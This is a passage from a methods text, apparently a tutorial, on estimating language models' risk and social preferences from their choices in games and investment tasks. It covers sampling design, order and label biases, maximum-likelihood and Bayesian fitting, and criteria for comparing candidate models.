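Turning reasoning off allows the shortcut but changes the behaviour being measured. When Buchanan and Foster had four small open-weight models explain themselves before choosing between investments, estimated risk aversion fell by more than 40% in two of them and rose by about a quarter in the other two. To learn how a model acts when it reasons, researchers should sample it with reasoning on.

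### Choice probabilities as random utility

Buchanan and Foster's method treats token scores as utilities because token sampling matches the logit rule described earlier. Researchers have to test whether the scores from different prompts fit a single utility function.

They tested it on twelve models, asking each to choose between investments described by an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures risk. The utility function was

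U = return − β × (return² + standard deviation²)

where β here measures risk aversion, not guilt. For example, an investment with a 5% return and a 10% standard deviation has a utility of 5 − 125β, and one with a 12% return and a 20% standard deviation has a utility of 12 − 544β. At a temperature of 1, the log odds of choosing one over the other are λ times the difference. A linear regression of the log odds on the differences in return and in the squared term therefore gives λ as the first slope, and β as minus the second slope divided by the first.

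All twelve models were risk-averse, with β between 0.003 and 0.011. With the fitted values, and ignoring any effect of the labels, Qwen 3 14B would choose the 12% investment 97% of the time and Ministral 3 8B 55% of the time. Every model gave a higher probability to an investment that had both a higher return and a lower risk, and few of their choices formed cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The formula explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the open-weight models' log odds. Buchanan and Foster also trained one model towards two chosen values of β, and their method's estimates were close to both.

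The same regression works for games. For weighted altruism, the log odds are λ times the difference in the player's own payoff plus λ*a* times the difference in the other player's payoff. Dividing the second slope by the first gives the altruism weight *a*.

### A hundred answers are not a hundred scenarios

If a model cooperates in 93 of 100 answers to one prisoner's dilemma, the investigator knows its cooperation rate in that scenario to within about five points, but very little about what it would do with other payoffs. Extra answers soon stop being useful even for that scenario. Huang and Diggans (2026) found in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* that the most probable answers of nine open-weight models settled quickly under repeated sampling.

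To see what this does to standard errors, suppose a model's cooperation rate varies across a large family of games, with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 30 points. If the investigator draws *J* scenarios from the family and collects *n* answers to each, the variance of the average cooperation rate is

0.09/*J* + 0.16/(*J* × *n*)

The 0.09 is the variance between scenarios, and the 0.16 is the average variance of a single answer within a scenario. Collecting more answers per scenario shrinks only the second term.

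| Scenarios | Answers to each | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 30.0 points |
| 10 | 100 | 9.6 points |
| 100 | 10 | 3.3 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.6 points |

An investigator who treated the 1,000 answers as independent would report about 1.6 points in every row.

Published data show the same problem. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, had six models make offers in an ultimatum game, using 16 prompts that combined four stakes with four descriptions of the players. Each model answered each prompt at least 50 times. A DeepSeek model offered an average of 33.1% of the money over 1,450 valid answers. The reported standard error of 0.5 percentage points treats these answers as independent, but the paper's regression results imply that the model's average offer ranged from about 6% to 54% depending on the prompt. Treating each prompt as one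 data point gives a standard error of about 4.8 points, which is a better guide to what the model would offer on new, similar prompts.

An arithmetic slip or an odd phrase can push all of a model's answers to one scenario in the same direction, even when each answer comes from a fresh conversation. Ordinary standard errors don't allow for this. They would be correct if the candidate described the model perfectly, because repeated answers would then be independent given the payoffs. The investigator can instead draw whole scenarios at random with replacement, keeping each scenario's answers together, then refit the candidate and repeat this many times. The standard deviation of the resulting estimates is the standard error. Scenarios that share payoffs but differ in wording or option order should also stay together.

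*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) followed this principle. It collected 1.35 million answers to 20 moral dilemmas but resampled the dilemmas, because so many calls give "stable cell estimates, not degrees of freedom".

For a fixed number of calls, then, the investigator should use many scenarios and few repetitions. Two answers per scenario are enough to start separating noise within scenarios from differences between them. More repetitions make sense if new scenarios are expensive to write. If a new scenario costs *c* times as much as an answer, the best number of answers per scenario is √(*c* × variance within scenarios / variance between scenarios). With the variances above and *c* = 20, that is about six. If a program generates scenarios by filling new payoffs into a template, *c* is close to zero.

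Repetitions are most useful near the point where the model switches from one option to the other. Buchanan and Foster show that the information in an answer is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of choosing the first option. This product is 0.25 when *p* is 50% and about 0.05 when *p* is 95%. They recommend a broad first round of scenarios, followed by a second round concentrated where *p* is near 50%.

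### Order, labels and wording

Irrelevant details also affect a model's choices most when it is nearly indifferent between the options. Buchanan and Foster showed the open-weight models each pair of investments in both orders and counted how often a model picked the same position both times. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one investment was plainly better. It happened 14% of the time when a higher return came with more risk, and 42% of the time when the two investments were about equally good.

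In *Fragile preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2026) asked nine models which of two paint colours was better for a child's room. They sorted the colours into four quality levels, which gave 36 combinations of model and quality. In 35 of the 36 combinations, the model picked the same position at least 98% of the time at a sampling temperature of zero.

That could mean the models were indifferent and used position to break ties, but a strong enough bias towards one position can also hide a real preference. In an example from Yin and colleagues, two colours have utilities of 5 and 5.1, and coming first adds 0.2. Without noise, whichever colour comes first wins. With noise of up to 0.4 in either direction, the better colour wins 87.5% of the time when it comes first and 37.5% when it comes second, or 62.5% overall. When they repeated the experiment with three models at a temperature of 1,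 they found a significant preference in 8 of 12 combinations.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) argues that models express indifference by choosing according to an option's position, and reports that its utility functions fit better when such answers were counted as a 50–50 preference. This is reasonable for true ties, but Yin and colleagues' results suggest that it would also erase some weak preferences. Showing the options in both orders at a temperature above zero, or reading the token probabilities, preserves these preferences.

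If a model's bias toward the option listed first adds a constant to that option's log odds, the investigator should average the log odds from the two orders, not the percentages. Suppose a model cooperates 90% of the time when cooperation is listed first and 40% when it is listed second. The percentages average to 65%, but averaging the log odds gives 71%, which is how often the model would cooperate without the bias.

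The effect of option order also varies between scenarios, so the investigator can't measure it in a few and assume it applies to the rest. Yin and colleagues found that models tended to favour the first option when the options were good and later ones when they were poor. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested 30 models on choices between short-term and long-term options, and order effects peaked at horizons of one to five years for most model families.

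Swapping two options while keeping "A" at the top changes each option's label and position together. Separating their effects takes four versions of the question, so that each option appears under each label in each position. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) instead gives the options random identifiers.

Yes-or-no questions are harder still, because a model can be biased towards the word "yes" or towards an affirmative verdict. Huang reversed questions ("do you approve?" and "do you oppose?") and varied the order and labels separately. With reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaned strongly towards the word "no" and more weakly towards the option printed last. GPT-5.6 Luna looked almost unbiased when the study only reversed the question, but varying the order and labels as well showed that it favoured an affirmative verdict, whatever the label. In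 an ultimatum game, the investigator could ask half the time whether the model accepts an offer and half the time whether it rejects it.

Changing the wording of a prompt can change estimates as much as switching models does. Ministral 3 8B's estimated risk aversion was 0.011 with Buchanan and Foster's main prompt and 0.004 with either of two paraphrases, while Gemma 4 31B's stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050. Huang and Diggans found that the choice of model generally mattered more than the wording. Replacing identical repetitions with several paraphrases needs no extra calls and shows whether a model's estimates are sensitive to wording.

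### Stakes and opponents

Araujo and Uhlig varied the stake from $10 to $10,000. They also varied whether the model was told it was playing for itself or advising a person, and whether it was told the responder was a human or another AI. The table shows approximate offers for three of the six models, as a percentage of the stake, at stakes of $10 and $10,000. The figures come from Araujo and Uhlig's regressions, with slightly negative values set to 0.

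| Who is playing | DeepSeek R1 32B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model against an AI | 54 → 6 | 50 → 5 | 9 → 6 |
| Model against a human | 50 → 50 | 11 → 29 | 17 → 19 |
| Model advising a human, against an AI | 10 → 10 | 0 → 86 | 2 → 0 |
| Model advising a human, against a human | 49 → 46 | 0 → 7 | 2 → 6 |

An investigator who used only the first row at $10 might conclude that the DeepSeek model wanted equal payoffs, and one who used only that row at $10,000 might conclude that it was selfish. For a selfish, altruistic or inequity-averse proposer, multiplying every payoff by 1,000 doesn't change which split is best, unless the proposer expects responders to accept a smaller share of a larger sum. As a responder to another AI, the DeepSeek model asked for at least 19% of $10 and about 9% of $10,000. If it expected others to respond as it did, that change is too small to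 explain a fall from 54% to 6%.

None of the candidate objectives has a term for whether the other player is human, so the investigator should fit the model's choices separately for each type of opponent or let the parameters differ between types. When the model is advising someone, the formula should use that person's payoff as the model's own.

The models also differed greatly as responders. The lowest share of the money they would accept averaged 0.2% for GPT-5 mini and 47% for Mistral 7B. Araujo and Uhlig compared offers with what responders would probably accept, assuming a threshold of 25% for human responders and using each model's own answers as the threshold for AI responders. They concluded that the models were not maximising the proposer's expected payoff, but this conclusion depends on the assumed thresholds. Many of the models' written explanations also mentioned the risk of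 rejection, which can lead even a selfish proposer to make a generous offer.

### Invalid answers, comprehension and settings

Suppose 100 calls produce 60 choices to cooperate, 20 to defect and 20 refusals. Dropping the refusals gives a cooperation rate of 75%, but the rate could have been anywhere from 60% to 80% if the model had answered every time. Retrying until the model gives a valid answer hides the same uncertainty. The investigator should report the number of invalid answers in each scenario, since refusals may be concentrated in a few scenarios. In Huang's study, two dilemmas about animals triggered refusals from particular providers, and the analysis kept them separate.

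Free-text answers avoid some formatting failures. Huang had models state a decision in their own words and used a second model to classify it. Classifiers from two model families agreed on 99.3% of the answers that both scored.

A model can give a valid answer even if it has misunderstood the game. Some of the explanations that Araujo and Uhlig collected described the ultimatum game as "zero-sum", although rejection leaves both players with nothing. The investigator can check the model's understanding by asking what each player would receive after a given pair of choices. This question is best asked in a separate conversation or after the choice, because asking it beforehand could change the choice.

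Each scenario should also start in a fresh conversation, unless the game has several rounds, so that earlier answers don't become part of the prompt. The investigator should record the exact model version and the date, because providers update their models. Buchanan and Foster, for instance, accessed Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite through a name ending in "latest", which Google can redirect to a newer model. The investigator should also record the temperature, the reasoning setting, the length limit and any rule that removes unlikely tokens before sampling, because such a rule can make a rare choice look impossible.

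### Does the model recognise the game?

The prisoner's dilemma probably appears many times in a language model's training data, so the model's choice may repeat a textbook answer. In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026), a model that was perfect on textbook games did much worse on games with newly generated payoffs. Giving the model solved examples lowered its success rate on games with two options per player from 34% to 10%, which suggests it was matching templates.

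Araujo and Uhlig think recall played little or no role in their results, judging from the models' explanations. They also warn that these explanations don't reliably show how a model arrived at an offer, so the explanations are weak evidence. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) argues against pure memorisation because models had distinct styles in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. But models could also differ because they learned different stock strategies.

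A more direct test is to disguise the game by changing its story but keeping its payoffs. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found that most models split money equally in dictator-style games, but moved towards maximising their own payoff when the prompt masked the social context. The models may have split the money equally because they recalled an answer to a familiar game, or because they were responding to the presence of another person, which the disguise removed.

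An unchanged choice is also hard to interpret. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) disguised noughts and crosses as a game of picking numbers that add up to 15. Models played about as well as before, but they often named the original game in their reasoning, so the disguise did not rule out recall.

Keeping the familiar story but changing the payoffs avoids both difficulties. With T = 2, R = 3, P = 0 and S = 1, cooperating earns a player one point more than defecting, whatever the other player does. A model that still defects because that is the textbook answer to a prisoner's dilemma is not responding to the payoffs. For a model that usually cooperates, the investigator can use T = 4, R = 1, P = 3 and S = 0, where cooperating lowers the model's payoff by 3 points and raises the other player's by only 1.

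## Estimating each candidate's parameters

Most candidates have free parameters, such as the guilt weight β and the precision λ. The investigator has to estimate these from the choices before comparing candidates. Maximum likelihood finds the set of values that makes the observed choices most probable, while Bayesian estimation gives every possible set of values a probability.

### Maximum likelihood

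Suppose a language model is the second mover in three scenarios and answers each one ten times. In the sequential prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, it cooperates nine times after cooperation and defects eight times after defection. In the game with payoffs of 4, 3, 2.8 and 2.5, it cooperates seven times after cooperation. To fit inequity aversion with envy fixed at α = 0, the investigator takes these steps:

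1. Pick trial values, such as β = 0.5 and λ = 1.
2. Compute the utility gap in each scenario. After cooperation, cooperating is worth 4β − 1 = 1 more than defecting in the first game, and 1.5β − 1 = −0.25 more in the second. After defection in the first game, defecting is worth 1 more.
3. Turn the gaps into probabilities with the logit rule.
4. Add up the logarithms of the probabilities of all 30 choices.
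5. Change the trial values and repeat until no change raises the total.

| Trial values | First game: cooperates after cooperation | First game: defects after defection | Second game: cooperates after cooperation | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5, λ = 1 | 73% | 73% | 44% | −16.8 |
| β = 0.92, λ = 3 | 99.97% | 95% | 76% | −20.7 |
| β = 0.92, λ = 1.02 (best fit) | 94% | 73% | 60% | −14.8 |
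| Observed | 90% | 80% | 70% | |

The second row has the right preferences, but its precision is too high, and most of its poor score comes from the one defection against a cooperator in the first game.

The search returns the best values and their log-likelihood. It can also return standard errors, which are smaller when the log-likelihood falls more sharply on either side of the peak. Here the standard error for β is 0.41, so a 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 1.7. Thirty choices are too few to estimate guilt with any accuracy.

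Some researchers use ordinary regression instead of a utility function. In *Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?*, Leng and Yuan (2023) had eight models choose between two allocations, with payoffs of 0, 200, 400 or 600 points for each player. They regressed the choices on four variables that recorded only which option paid the model more, improved its position relative to the other player, was more equal and had the larger total. The regression can show which of these considerations are associated with the model's choices, but not how many points the model would give up for equality, because it treats a sacrifice of 200 points the same as one of 600.

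### Limits, starting points and standard errors

The precision λ has to be positive, so investigators often search over its logarithm, which can take any value. Doing the same for a preference weight forces it to be positive too, so an investigator who estimates the logarithm of envy can't discover that a model prefers the other player to be ahead. If the best value of a weight lies on a limit, the usual standard error no longer applies, and refitting with wider limits is useful for seeing where the best value then falls.

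A search moves uphill from its starting point and may stop at a minor peak instead of the highest one. The log-likelihood has no minor peaks for the simplest candidates, in which utility is a sum of weighted payoff terms and the noise model is the logit rule alone. Lapses, discounting and mixtures of types can all create them. For candidates with any of these features, the investigator should run the search from perhaps 20 random starting points and check that several reach the same best score.

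Starting the search from several points is useful even for simple candidates. If two searches reach the same log-likelihood with different parameter values, we can't use the choices to distinguish between those values.

The investigator can estimate standard errors with the bootstrap over scenarios described earlier. With few scenarios, the refits may vary a lot because one scenario carries most of the information about a parameter. In an experiment with 18 scenarios, any given scenario is missing from about 36% of the resamples.

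### Bayesian estimation

Bayesian estimation starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the parameters that describes how plausible each value is before the choices are observed. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling the result to sum to one gives the posterior, which describes how plausible each value is afterwards.

With several parameters, the rescaling is hard to calculate directly, so computers draw samples from the posterior instead. A simple method works like this:

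1. Start from any parameter values and propose a small random change.
2. Compute prior × likelihood for the old and new values.
3. Move to the new values if they score higher. If they score lower, move with a probability equal to the new score divided by the old one.
4. Record the current values and repeat many thousands of times.

In the example above, with a flat prior, the sampler would always accept a proposal to move from β = 0.5 and λ = 1 to the best fit. It would accept the reverse move about one time in seven, because the log-likelihood is 1.95 lower and e^−1.95 is 0.14. Over a long run, the sampler visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The investigator discards the early samples and runs several samplers from different starting points to check that they agree.

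The result is a large set of samples of plausible parameter values, from which the investigator can report an average, a 95% interval, or the probability that guilt is larger than envy. The samples also show which parameters trade off against each other, which a list of separate standard errors does not show.

### When the choices are too uniform

Suppose a model always cooperates with cooperators and always defects on defectors in the 4/3/1/0 game. With α = 0, the choices show only that β is above 1/4, so 0.3 and 0.9 fit equally well, and λ has no finite best value. A computer search will report some large λ, but that value depends only on when the search stopped.

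This is common with language models. In a dictator game that Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) ran for *What Do LLMs Want?*, Google's Gemma 3 offered nothing every time, so they could not estimate its parameters. They suggest that its aversion to inequality is quite low. But a dictator keeps everything whenever guilt is below 1/2, so Gemma 3's guilt could be higher than the average person's and it would still offer nothing.

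Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, had a similar problem estimating envy. LLaMa 2 13B, an early open model from Meta, rejected every offer in their ultimatum games, and its estimated envy was so large that they left it off their chart. A responder who rejects an offer of 45% of the money must have an α above 4.5, one who rejects 49% must have an α above 24.5, and no value of α explains rejecting half.

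A single mistake makes the estimate of λ finite, but the estimate then depends on that mistake. If the better option is worth 1 unit more, one mistake in 20 choices gives λ = 2.9 and one in 100 gives λ = 4.6.

Bootstrapping doesn't reveal the problem. If a model gives the same answer every time it sees a scenario, resampling its answers always produces the same dataset, so the bootstrap standard error is zero. A better check is to fix β at a series of values, refit the other parameters at each one, and plot the best log-likelihood. If the curve is flat above 1/4, the investigator should report 1/4 as a lower bound on β rather than give a point estimate.

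A prior also produces finite estimates, but they then depend partly on the prior. The table shows this for a selfish candidate and a model that defects 20 times out of 20 when defecting earns 1 point more. It uses an exponential prior for λ, which makes larger values less plausible.

| Prior mean of λ | Posterior median | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 1.5 to 6.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.0 to 40 |

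Both posteriors rule out very low precision, because a player choosing nearly at random would have cooperated at least once. The priors almost entirely determine their upper ends. A flat prior that extends to infinity gives no valid posterior, because the result can't be rescaled to sum to one.

Estimates of the preference weights also depend on the prior. If λ is very high and the prior for β is uniform from 0 to 1, the posterior average in the first example is about 0.63, halfway between 1/4 and 1. Extending the prior to 2 raises the average to about 1.13. An investigator who reports either number should also report how it changes with the prior.

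### One utility function for GPT-4o

Lu and colleagues fitted a single utility function to GPT-4o's choices in three games: a sequential prisoner's dilemma, a trust game and an ultimatum game. Each game had six sets of payoffs, and they ran all 18 scenarios in each of 50 sessions. They sampled at a temperature of 1, limited answers to 20 characters and dropped the 3.2% of answers that broke the required format.

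In each scenario GPT-4o stated a complete plan. In the prisoner's dilemma, the plan covered what it would do as first mover, after cooperation and after defection, so it was choosing among eight plans. In the other two games it was choosing among four. It also stated what it expected the other player to do. The utility of a plan is

U = (1 − κ) × *expected own payoff* + κ × *own payoff if both players follow the plan* − α × *expected shortfall* − β × *expected lead*

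where the shortfall is how far the model ends up behind the other player, the lead is how far it ends up ahead, and the expectations use GPT-4o's stated beliefs. Lu and colleagues put these utilities into the logit rule and maximised the likelihood over all the scenarios together. The table compares their estimates with those of van Leeuwen and Alger for human subjects. Standard errors are in brackets.

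| Parameter | GPT-4o | Human subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Envy, α | 0.035 (0.005) | 0.16 (0.01) |
| Guilt, β | 0.610 (0.014) | 0.24 (0.02) |
| *Homo moralis* weight, κ | 0.054 (0.014) | 0.10 (0.01) |
| Noise scale, 1/precision | 1.77 (0.08) | 7.19 (0.45) |

In Lu and colleagues' paper, λ is a noise scale, the reciprocal of the precision used here, so a smaller λ means more consistent choices. When one plan has 5 units more utility than another, the fitted odds of choosing the better plan are about 17 to 1 for GPT-4o and 2 to 1 for the human subjects. But GPT-4o's choices hardly changed with the payoffs, so this consistency may have little to do with weighing them.

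The data came close to the failure described above. In 41 of the 42 decisions across the 18 scenarios, GPT-4o chose the cooperative or accepting option at least 86% or at most 8% of the time. Ignoring κ, a player who always cooperates with cooperators in all six prisoner's dilemmas must have a β above 0.56. The game with T = 90, R = 45 and S = 10 sets this bound, and the estimate of 0.61 is just above it.

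GPT-4o's decisions were split only in the ultimatum game, where it accepted an offer of 15 points, with 85 for the proposer, in 54% of its answers. Rejection would have left both players with 10. A player indifferent between accepting and rejecting this offer has an α of 5/70, or about 0.07. The fitted value is half that because it is also fitted to the other 17 scenarios. In the human experiment, 81% accepted the same offer.

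The standard errors are probably too small. Lu and colleagues computed them from 300 bootstrap samples, drawing observations within blocks of the data, so nearly every sample included all 18 scenarios. The standard errors therefore measure how much the estimates would change if GPT-4o answered the same questions again. The estimates could change much more with different payoffs, especially α, because much of the information about envy comes from the split decision.

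Lu and colleagues also point out that κ is harder to estimate when a player expects others to behave as it does. The player's expected payoff then equals the payoff it would get if both followed its plan, so κ has no effect on the value of that plan, and only the plans the player rejected provide information about κ. They use this to explain an unexpected estimate for a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o. The problem is less severe for GPT-4o itself, whose stated beliefs about others differed considerably from its own behaviour.

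### Inequity aversion in dictator-style games

Cook and colleagues fitted inequity aversion to each of several open-weight models. The model divided a sum of money by offering a proportion *p* to another player. If the other player rejected the offer, the model kept everything, so unlike in an ultimatum game it had no reason to fear rejection. In the main experiment, each model gave about 120 answers to prompts that varied the sum, the point of view and whether the model had to explain itself. The fit assumes that the other player accepts:

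U = (1 − *p*) − α × max(1 − 2*p*, 0) − β × max(2*p* − 1, 0)

Cook and colleagues swap the usual letters, so their α is guilt, which applies when the model is ahead, and their β is envy, which applies when it is behind. They also report their estimates as logarithms, and the table shows them converted back for four of the models.

| Model | Guilt (their α) | Envy (their β) | Noise scale |
|---|---|---|---|
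| OLMo 2 | 3.68 | 1.10 | 0.37 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 2.32 | 1.75 | 0.29 |
| Phi 4 | 1.48 | 1.82 | 0.31 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.17 | 3.30 | 0.38 |

Cook and colleagues conclude that every model they could fit except Maverick dislikes inequality more than people do. Their human figures, from Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis, convert to 0.42 for α and 0.49 for β. They don't say whether they swapped α and β for these figures too, but all the models' estimates except Maverick's guilt estimate are above both figures.

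The envy estimates are not reliable, because this game can't separate the three parameters. Under the formula, the log odds of offering half instead of 40% are 0.1 × (2α − 1) divided by the noise scale, and the log odds of offering half instead of 60% are 0.1 × (1 + 2β) divided by the noise scale. These two log odds determine the probability of every offer, so the data can fix only two quantities. For Phi 4, a guilt of 0.81, an envy of 0.24 and a noise scale of 0.1 predict exactly the same choices as the published estimates. So do a guilt of 0.71, no envy and a noise scale of 0.07. Starting the search from several points would have shown that different estimates fit equally well. Bootstrap errors can still be small if every search starts in the same place and stops at a similar point.

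Envy is also hard to measure in this game because a dictator falls behind only by giving away more than half, which a selfish player would never do on purpose. The only evidence about envy is how rarely the model makes such offers by mistake, and that depends on the noise scale.

The conclusion about guilt is stronger. Whatever the noise scale, a model that offers half more often than smaller amounts must have a guilt weight above 1/2, which is higher than the human average. We don't know how far above 1/2 the weight is.

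Responders' choices in the ultimatum game provide evidence about envy. Ross and colleagues estimated envy from the offers that models rejected and guilt from the offers that models made. They found less envy and more guilt in the models than in people. The guilt estimates may be too high, because a model could also make generous offers to avoid rejection.

### Pooling, separate fits and types

An investigator can fit one set of parameters to all the data or a separate set for each model, prompt or persona. Pooling the data gives smaller standard errors but can produce an average that describes none of these cases. For example, GPT-4o cooperated with defectors 2% of the time under Lu and colleagues' main prompt, a machine-readable version of the instructions for human subjects, and 95% of the time under the original instructions. Parameters fitted to both sets of answers would predict that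 it cooperates with defectors about half the time, which is far from its behavior under either prompt.

Separate fits would not have fully solved the problem, because no single α fits both games even under one wording. Leaving κ aside, a player needs an α below −0.25 to cooperate with a defector in the 90/75/30/10 game. But with the original instructions, GPT-4o still accepted the 15-to-85 split only 54% of the time, which suggests an α slightly above zero.

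Pooling across other variations does little harm. Lu and colleagues raised the value of a point from $0.50 to $50 and $5,000, and cooperation with defectors stayed between 2% and 8%. Cook and colleagues gave models 60 fictional personas, such as an accountant or a secretary, and collected about 25,000 answers from each of seven models. The persona explained roughly two-thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's offers but less than 6% for every other model. Pooling across personas would therefore hide much of the variation in Gemma 3's offers but little of the variation in the other models' offers.

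A hierarchical Bayesian model falls between these extremes. It gives each prompt its own parameters but assumes that they come from a common distribution, which it estimates at the same time. If every answer to one prompt is the same, the estimates for the other prompts keep that prompt's estimated λ from becoming infinite. This in effect uses the other prompts as a prior, which is sensible only if the prompts are similar.

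Researchers who study people often use a mixture of types instead. *Mixture models*, a chapter of an online textbook, explains that picking one winning candidate for a whole experiment makes little sense if different candidates describe substantial shares of the participants. A mixture model estimates those shares. For each person, it multiplies the probabilities of all their choices under each type and averages the results, using the shares as weights. Suppose 40% of people are altruists, who give with probability 0.9, and 60% are selfish and give with probability 0.2. The probability that someone gives three times in a row is 0.4 × 0.9³ + 0.6 × 0.2³, or 0.296. Nearly all of this comes from the first term, so a person who gives three times is 98% likely to be an altruist.

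Bruhin and colleagues found three types among their students. Two were altruistic to different degrees. Students of the third type were selfish unless they were behind, in which case they put a large negative weight on the other person's payoff. People stayed in the same type over time, and separate estimates for each person predicted their choices in other games little or no better than the three types did. Van Leeuwen and Alger found that two or three types described their subjects well. Every type combined some *homo moralis* motivation with a dislike of being ahead, of being behind, or both.

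These results depend on having many people who each make many choices. When one language model supplies all the answers, it isn't obvious what corresponds to a person. A session in Lu and colleagues' study doesn't, because the researchers grouped scenarios into sessions only for convenience in coding, and GPT-4o answered each scenario in a separate conversation. Any "type" estimated by session would therefore reflect sampling chance. If the behaviour changes with the prompt or persona, the investigator already knows which answers belong together and can fit each group separately.

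A type could still mean something within one prompt if the model settles on a different approach in each conversation. As with preferences that vary between choices, detecting this takes more than one choice per conversation. Given two dictator scenarios, a model with a generous type and a selfish type would share in both or in neither. But a model that has its first answer in context may repeat it to be consistent, which would also look like a type. Reversing the order of the scenarios helps to check for this. If one scenario strongly favours sharing and the other strongly favours keeping, and the second answer matches the first in both orders, the model is probably copying its first answer.

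## Scoring the candidates against one another

A candidate with more free parameters can fit more patterns of choices, including accidental ones, so it is unfair to compare candidates by their best log-likelihoods alone. Investigators correct for this with several methods. Each is designed for a different question, so two methods can rank different candidates first on the same choices.

The second mover from the earlier example is a test case. In the 4/3/1/0 game, it cooperates 90 times out of 100 after the first mover cooperates, and defects 80 times out of 100 after the first mover defects.

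### AIC and BIC

AIC and BIC both start from the log-likelihood and add a penalty for each free parameter. Lower scores are better.

AIC = 2*k* − 2 ln *L*

BIC = *k* ln *n* − 2 ln *L*

Here *L* is the candidate's highest likelihood, *k* is the number of free parameters (including the precision λ), and *n* is the number of choices.

AIC estimates how well the fitted candidate would predict new choices in the same scenarios. A candidate fits the choices used to estimate its parameters better than it would fit new ones, so its log-likelihood overstates how well it would predict new choices by about one unit per free parameter, and AIC corrects for this. BIC approximates the probability of the choices under the candidate, averaged over all plausible parameter values instead of taken at the best-fitting ones. With 200 choices, BIC adds a penalty of 5.3 points per parameter and AIC adds 2.

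| Candidate | Free parameters | Log-likelihood | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0 | −138.6 | 277.3 | 277.3 |
| Selfish | 1 | −138.6 | 279.3 | 282.6 |
| Total payoff (utilitarian) | 1 | −137.6 | 277.3 | 280.6 |
| Inequity aversion, α = 0 | 2 | −82.5 | 169.1 | 175.7 |
| Inequity aversion, α free | 3 | −82.5 | 171.1 | 181.0 |
| Own payoff with penalty | 2 | −82.5 | 169.1 | 175.7 |

The model defected in only 90 of its 200 choices, so the selfish candidate fits best with λ = 0. It then gives cooperation and defection equal probability, as a coin toss would, and scores worse than the coin toss on BIC because it has an extra parameter. The total-payoff candidate predicts the same cooperation rate after either opening move, and its best-fitting rate is 55%. It also scores worse than the coin toss on BIC.

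Inequity aversion with α = 0 ties with the penalty because guilt and the penalty have the same effect in this game. A reciprocity candidate with only γ free would get the same scores, and so would a *homo moralis* who cooperates first. Freeing α makes the score worse, but we can't tell from these choices how envious the model is, so the worse score isn't evidence that it lacks envy.

The score of −82.5 is also no evidence that any of these candidates describes the model well. Each tied candidate uses two parameters to fit two frequencies. An investigator with no theory could also get −82.5, the highest log-likelihood possible for these choices, by giving each situation its own probability. The penalty candidate can match any pair of rates, as long as the model defects at least half the time after defection and cooperates at least as often after cooperation as after defection. For example,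 it would have fitted just as exactly if the model had cooperated 70% of the time after cooperation and defected 60% of the time after defection. To test the fit, the investigator needs a third frequency, from a game with different payoffs.

BIC's penalty depends on what counts as an observation. The example has 200 choices but only two scenarios. Counting scenarios instead of choices lowers the penalty from 5.3 points per parameter to 0.7, which is less than AIC's 2. When most of the choices are repeated answers to the same scenarios, the investigator should calculate BIC both ways and distrust the result if the winner changes.

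Scores are comparable only if every candidate's likelihood covers the same choices and follows the same conventions. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compared three models of how people and language models make risky decisions with a partner. An earlier study released fits for 764 people, but its files stored the likelihoods of two of the models under different conventions. When Okada and colleagues recalculated everything under one convention, the share of people best described by the third model fell from 90% to 68%.

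### Likelihood-ratio and Vuong tests

AIC and BIC rank candidates but don't show whether a difference could be due to chance. If one candidate is a special case of another, the investigator can use a likelihood-ratio test. For example, own payoff with a penalty becomes selfishness when ξ = 0. The test answers whether the extra parameter improves the fit by more than luck would if the simpler candidate were true. Its statistic is

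2 × (ln *L* of the larger candidate − ln *L* of the smaller one)

The investigator compares this statistic with a chi-squared distribution that has one degree of freedom per extra parameter. When the penalty is compared with selfishness, the statistic is 2 × (138.6 − 82.5), or about 112. Luck alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time. (If ξ can't be negative, the usual threshold falls to 2.71.) But rejecting selfishness doesn't establish the penalty, because inequity aversion fits better than selfishness by exactly as much. When inequity aversion with α free is compared with the version where α = 0, the statistic is zero.

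Total payoff is not a special case of the penalty candidate, so comparing those two requires a different test. Quang Vuong proposed one in 1989 that answers which of two candidates is closer to the process that produced the choices, even if both are wrong. For each choice, the investigator subtracts the log probability under one candidate from the log probability under the other. The statistic is

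*z* = sum of the differences / (√*n* × their standard deviation)

In the example, the differences between the penalty and total payoff add up to 55.1 and have a standard deviation of 0.62, so *z* is 6.3. A value beyond about 2 in either direction would be unusual if the two candidates were equally close. Every difference between the penalty and inequity aversion is zero, so the standard deviation is also zero and *z* is undefined. Vuong's full procedure therefore first checks that the differences vary.

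The value of 6.3 applies only to these two scenarios. To generalize to a wider family of games, the investigator should treat each scenario's total difference as one observation and use many more than two scenarios.

### Marginal likelihoods and Bayes factors

The marginal likelihood is a candidate's likelihood averaged over its prior:

marginal likelihood = ∫ likelihood(parameters) × prior(parameters) d(parameters)

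The marginal likelihood is the probability of these choices under a candidate before anyone has fitted it. It automatically penalizes flexible candidates. If a candidate's prior is spread evenly over ten parameter values and only one of them fits the choices, the marginal likelihood is about a tenth of the likelihood at that value. The ratio of two marginal likelihoods is a Bayes factor. A Bayes factor of 10 means the choices were ten times as probable under the first candidate as under the second.

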